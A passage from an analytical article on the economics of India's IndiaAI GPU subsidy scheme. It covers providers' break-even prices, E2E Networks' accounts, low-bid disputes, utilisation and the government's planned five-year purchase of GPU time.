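Subbarao also complained that much of the available hardware suits inference better than training the largest models. IndiaAI's list of approved capacity doesn't support this, because H100s, H200s and B200s make up 72% of it, though the chips that providers have installed may be a different mix. Subbarao also raised concerns about reliability, citing past downtime at AIRAWAT, a government-backed AI supercomputer, and said the mission had not yet fully worked out how to guarantee a level of service that researchers can plan around.

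Interruptions alone would rarely cancel out the saving. A user would have to lose about 65% of the paid hours before a subsidised H100 cost as much per useful hour as one at the October index price of $2.74. Delay can cost more, because a company keeps paying its engineers while they wait. Ashish Taneja, chief executive of the investment firm growX ventures, said that a three- or four-month wait for a GPU can set a whole engineering team back a quarter, and that this hurts far more than using an older chip.

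## How to judge whether providers can earn a margin

An H100 at ₹153 an hour covers its costs if customers rent it for about 60–80% of the year, depending mostly on how long the chip stays useful. E2E Networks, which publishes detailed accounts, is now profitable, but most of its revenue comes from outside the IndiaAI mission. Demand from the mission's users has been weak enough that the government now plans to buy GPU time itself, five years at a time.

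### What the provider receives

Price matching reduces what a provider earns per hour, while the subsidy only changes who pays. Under the tender terms that NDTV quotes, IndiaAI pays "for the utilised AI services" of approved projects up to the approved subsidy. The user pays the rest, according to IndiaAI's portal guidance. For an H100 at ₹153 an hour, the provider gets ₹91.80 from the user and ₹61.20 from the government.

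Two orders that IndiaAI placed with E2E in 2025 support this reading. One, for Gan AI, covered 1,024 H200s for twelve months at ₹88.02 crore, according to India Infoline's *E2E Networks Wins ₹88 Crore GPU Infrastructure Contract from IndiaAI* (2025). Spread over every hour of the year, that is about ₹98 per GPU-hour, close to the first-round L1 price of ₹100 for a twelve-month rental.

The other order was for Gnani AI. JM Financial Services' *E2E Networks jumps after receiving order worth Rs 177-cr from MeitY* (2025) puts it at 12,994,560 GPU-hours over 360 days, equivalent to 1,504 GPUs running continuously. The price works out to about ₹136 per GPU-hour for a mix of H100s and H200s. That is more than the twelve-month L1 price of either chip, possibly because the order includes tax or other services. Both customers are building foundation models, and the government reportedly pays the full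 computing cost of that work.

A provider doesn't earn money from an order at once. IndiaAI allocated the GPUs to Gnani at the start of September 2025, but in December E2E Networks (2025) told the stock exchange that it expected the full allocation to go live only in mid-January. Payment was slow too. In E2E Networks' *Q3 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), managing director Tarun Dua said that IndiaAI was moving from quarterly to monthly payments. A quarter's bill on the Gnani order is about ₹44 crore.

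### The break-even sum

A provider breaks even when the hours it sells pay for the hardware, the interest and the running costs:

Break-even price per hour = (capital cost per GPU × capital recovery factor) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation) + running cost per hour

Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for. The capital recovery factor is the fraction of the purchase price that the provider must recover each year to repay it with interest. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, it is r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

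If we assume, without reported costs, that an H100 costs ₹30 lakh (₹3 million), including its share of the server and network, and that the provider borrows at 10% and rents out the chip for five years, the capital recovery factor is 0.264. The provider then has to recover ₹7.91 lakh a year, or ₹90 per rented hour at full use, ₹113 at 80% and ₹151 at 60%.

E2E's own figures are a little more favourable. An analyst on the January call cited ₹1,100 crore of equipment for about 4,000 units of capacity, or ₹27.5 lakh each. E2E writes off its equipment over six years. Its *Integrated Filing* for April–June 2026 shows finance costs of ₹10.05 crore, or about 9% a year on the ₹450 crore loan the company reported in July.

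E2E Networks' accounts also allow an estimate of running costs. In its *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the company reported April–June revenue of ₹1,568 million and earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of ₹1,179 million, so it spent ₹389 million on running the business. It had about 5,100 GPUs live at the end of the quarter, but 1,024 of them had been live only since mid-May, so it had roughly 10 million GPU-hours to sell. Its running costs were therefore about ₹39 per available GPU-hour, including about ₹23 for data centres and electricity.

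The table uses ₹40 an hour for running costs in both cases.

| Share of hours rented | Break-even price: ₹30 lakh, 10% interest, five years | Break-even price: ₹27.5 lakh, 9% interest, six years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ₹130 | ₹110 |
| 80% | ₹153 | ₹127 |
| 60% | ₹191 | ₹157 |

At the on-demand L1 price of ₹153, the provider breaks even at 80% utilisation under the first set of assumptions and at 62% with E2E's figures. More than half of the difference comes from the sixth year of use. The 60% row is somewhat optimistic, because staff and rent cost the same when a GPU is idle.

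Long rentals leave less room for a margin. The first-round L1 price for twelve months was ₹130, which only just covers the cost of a fully rented GPU under the first set of assumptions.

The B200 breaks even at about the same utilisation as the H100. E2E paid ₹600–650 crore for 1,024 B200s, or ₹59–63 lakh each, and its finance chief, Nitin Jain, expected 75–80% of the revenue to remain after running costs. Assuming E2E's interest rate and six-year hardware life, a B200 at the L1 price of ₹290.70 needs about 64–73% utilisation to break even.

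### What E2E's accounts show

E2E moved from loss to profit at about the utilisation that the formula predicts. It lost ₹57 million in October–December 2025 and ended that quarter with 60–65% of its capacity in use. In the next quarter it made a profit of ₹64 million, and utilisation reached about 80% in March, according to E2E Networks' *Q4 & FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Jain attributed the company's ₹156 million loss for the full financial year entirely to depreciation on its GPUs.

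The January–March accounts show running costs of ₹375 million and depreciation of ₹513 million on about 3,900 units of capacity. That is ₹105 for every available hour, before interest. A provider with those costs would need to rent out 69% of its hours at ₹153 an hour to cover them.

Profits have since grown quickly. Free Press Journal's *E2E Networks Q2 FY27 revenue jumps to ₹2,238 Mn* reports a net profit of ₹727 million for July–September 2026. But this doesn't show that L1 prices are profitable, because the company's average revenue per GPU-hour was higher than L1 prices could have produced. Quartr's *E2E Networks Q2 26/27 earnings summary* (2026) reports about 5,100 live GPUs, including 1,024 B200s, so revenue was about ₹199 per available GPU-hour, counting idle hours. If IndiaAI users had rented every B200 at ₹290.70 and every other GPU at ₹153, with no idle hours, the average would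 have been only about ₹181.

The comparison is rough because some of E2E's revenue comes from ordinary processors, storage and software, but other customers are probably paying more than IndiaAI does. In July, Dua said that about 20–21% of revenue came from the mission and about 37% from foreign customers.

The Gan AI order appears to have a thin margin by comparison. If an H200 cost no more than E2E's average unit, hardware and interest would take ₹70 of the ₹98 an hour and the data centre another ₹23, leaving ₹5 for staff, software and profit. Such an order is still worth having if the GPUs would otherwise be idle, and Dua said developers who train models on E2E's GPUs are very likely to run the finished models there too.

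### The dispute over low bids

Bidders have disagreed about the prices since the first round. A.S. Rajgopal, chief executive of NxtGen, which set several of the lowest prices, denied that they were predatory. He said that losses add up in a business with recurring revenue and that NxtGen wanted "to make a fair margin", according to Bizz Buzz's *India AI mission GPU hourly pricing aggressively low* (2025). Other bidders worried that their foreign customers would ask for the same rates.

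By 2026 providers were complaining more about costs. Cyfuture, RackBank and Yotta, all bidders in the fourth round, pointed to expensive memory, a weak rupee, one-year contracts and aggressive bids from smaller companies. Cyfuture had itself set eight of the second-round prices by bidding 10% below the old ones.

The complaints about costs are well founded. E2E raised its own GPU and processor prices in 2026, partly because memory cost more. Because the rupee has weakened, an imported chip costs about 13% more than in January 2025. That alone raises the break-even price for a new H100 at 80% utilisation from ₹153 to about ₹167. A provider can pass this increase on to commercial customers, but the ceiling on bids keeps it from raising the L1 price. Providers that bought their chips before the rupee fell are much less affected.

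The complaint about contract length is also reasonable. E2E expected its first 1,024 B200s to bring in about ₹250 crore a year and to leave ₹188–200 crore after running costs. At that rate, it would take three to three and a half years to recover the purchase price, before interest. A one-year contract covers at most a third of that time, and the provider has to find other customers for the rest.

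It is harder to tell whether small bidders force prices too low. A small company can bid a price that it can't sustain, and that price binds its rivals even if the company never installs many chips, so an efficient provider could lose money because of a competitor's mistake.

The usual reply is that no provider has to match the lowest bid, and that companies have kept bidding. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that Yotta plans to order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 45,000 GB300s. Yotta clearly expects to make money from GPUs, though perhaps mostly from customers other than IndiaAI.

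But a company can sensibly accept a price that doesn't cover its full costs. Once it owns an H100, it does better renting the chip out at any price above the ₹40 running cost than leaving it idle. To justify buying another one, it needs at least ₹110–130, even if customers rent the chip all year. Matching the L1 price therefore shows that it covers the running cost of chips companies already own. Whether they keep buying new chips for IndiaAI's users is a better test of whether the price is sustainable.

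### Slow installation

Companies whose winning bids were too low might delay buying the hardware, and some winners did delay. First-round winners had until 7 August 2025 to install their GPUs. Around mid-2025, Jio and CtrlS, which had both set L1 prices, had installed none. Jio was still procuring 752 H200s and 268 MI300Xs, and CtrlS had shared purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation.

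But other companies were also late. NxtGen had installed 51% of its GPUs, and Yotta nearly half. Yotta had not set the price for any GPU in the first round.

The delays are weak evidence that the bids were too low, because supply problems can also cause long delays. E2E had received its first 1,024 B200s by mid-January 2026 but did not get them running until mid-May. Dua blamed global supply chains and said that a single missing component can delay an entire deployment.

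### How much of the capacity is in use

Providers need high utilisation, but the mission's own users have left many GPUs idle. Around the end of 2025, IndiaAI had assigned 21,986 of its 38,183 GPUs, or 58%, to projects. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users and only 15,114 GPUs in use, out of around 40,000 on offer. It suggested that slow approvals might be the cause.

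Actual use can also fall short of what IndiaAI assigns. Dua said in April that E2E had given the mission's users as much capacity as they needed, without insisting that they take more. E2E reached 80% utilisation by selling the rest elsewhere. The official shares therefore reflect how much capacity IndiaAI's users need and don't measure the providers' overall utilisation.

The 93.18 lakh GPU-hours the government has sanctioned for 237 projects can't include all the foundation-model work, because the Gnani order alone is for 130 lakh hours. The government's reply to parliament in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* lists the 20 foundation models separately, so the 237 projects probably belong to the mission's other users.

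If so, those users need only about 3% of the pool, because their 93.18 lakh hours would keep 1,064 GPUs busy for one year. At ₹153 an hour, those hours would be worth ₹143 crore, less than E2E alone earned in July–September 2026. Most of the demand must come from a small number of companies building foundation models, and a provider could lose a large part of its IndiaAI revenue when one of them finishes training.

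The spending figures also suggest moderate demand. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* put the total subsidy allocated by May 2026 at about ₹1,326 crore, or 29% of the mission's five-year computing budget.

### Sales abroad and the five-year purchase

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore planned to encourage providers to sell computing power to customers worldwide at commercial rates. The providers had asked for this, and the official said it would keep them profitable until Indian demand picked up.

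Foreign sales help providers by filling idle hours and bringing in a higher price. For example, a provider might buy an H100 for ₹30 lakh, with 10% interest and a five-year life. If IndiaAI users rent it for half the year at ₹153 an hour and it otherwise sits idle, the provider loses about ₹34 per available hour. If foreign customers rent it for another 30% of the hours at ₹266, the October index price for completed rentals, the provider instead makes about ₹34 per available hour.

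This leaves the risk with the provider, which still has to find customers and earns less if world prices fall. Foreign customers who know the L1 price may also bargain for it, as bidders feared in 2025. E2E already earned more than a third of its revenue abroad before the announcement, so the policy may not change much for some companies.

A bigger change is that the government will buy five years of GPU time in the latest 10,000-GPU round and pass it on to users as they apply. An official said the commitment would also help providers attract investors. With every hour sold in advance, the break-even price for the same H100 falls from ₹153 to ₹130, and the provider can recover the GPU's full purchase price from one contract.

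Private customers rarely commit for so long. Dua said in July that some wanted contracts of one to three years. E2E's largest recent deal is worth about ₹1,000 crore, covers Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) and runs to June 2029, according to Business Standard's *E2E Network inks Rs 1,000-cr AI infrastructure deal* (2026).

Under the new terms, the government pays for idle GPUs. The official gave the example of the AMD MI300X, which has an on-demand price of ₹168 an hour. Under the old terms, the government pays about ₹67 for an hour on that chip if an eligible user takes it and nothing if nobody does. Under the new terms, it pays the full ₹168 for an unused hour.

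Renting 10,000 GPUs for five years at the on-demand price of ₹168 an hour would cost about ₹7,360 crore, 61% more than the mission's computing budget of ₹4,563 crore. A five-year price should be lower, and users' payments would recover up to 60% of the cost if users took every hour. But if demand stays as weak as officials describe, the government will recover much less.

The government also takes on much of the risk that the chips become outdated. By 2031 it could be committed to 2026 prices for time on five-year-old hardware. Dua, however, said E2E's earlier GPUs were still in strong demand and that seven to eight years was a reasonable working life. If he is right, the provider gains most, because it will own a paid-off GPU that it can keep renting out after the government's five years end.

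The provider still has to keep the machines running and pay for electricity, and it can't charge more if market prices rise. The government does not appear to have announced the winners or their prices by early December 2026.
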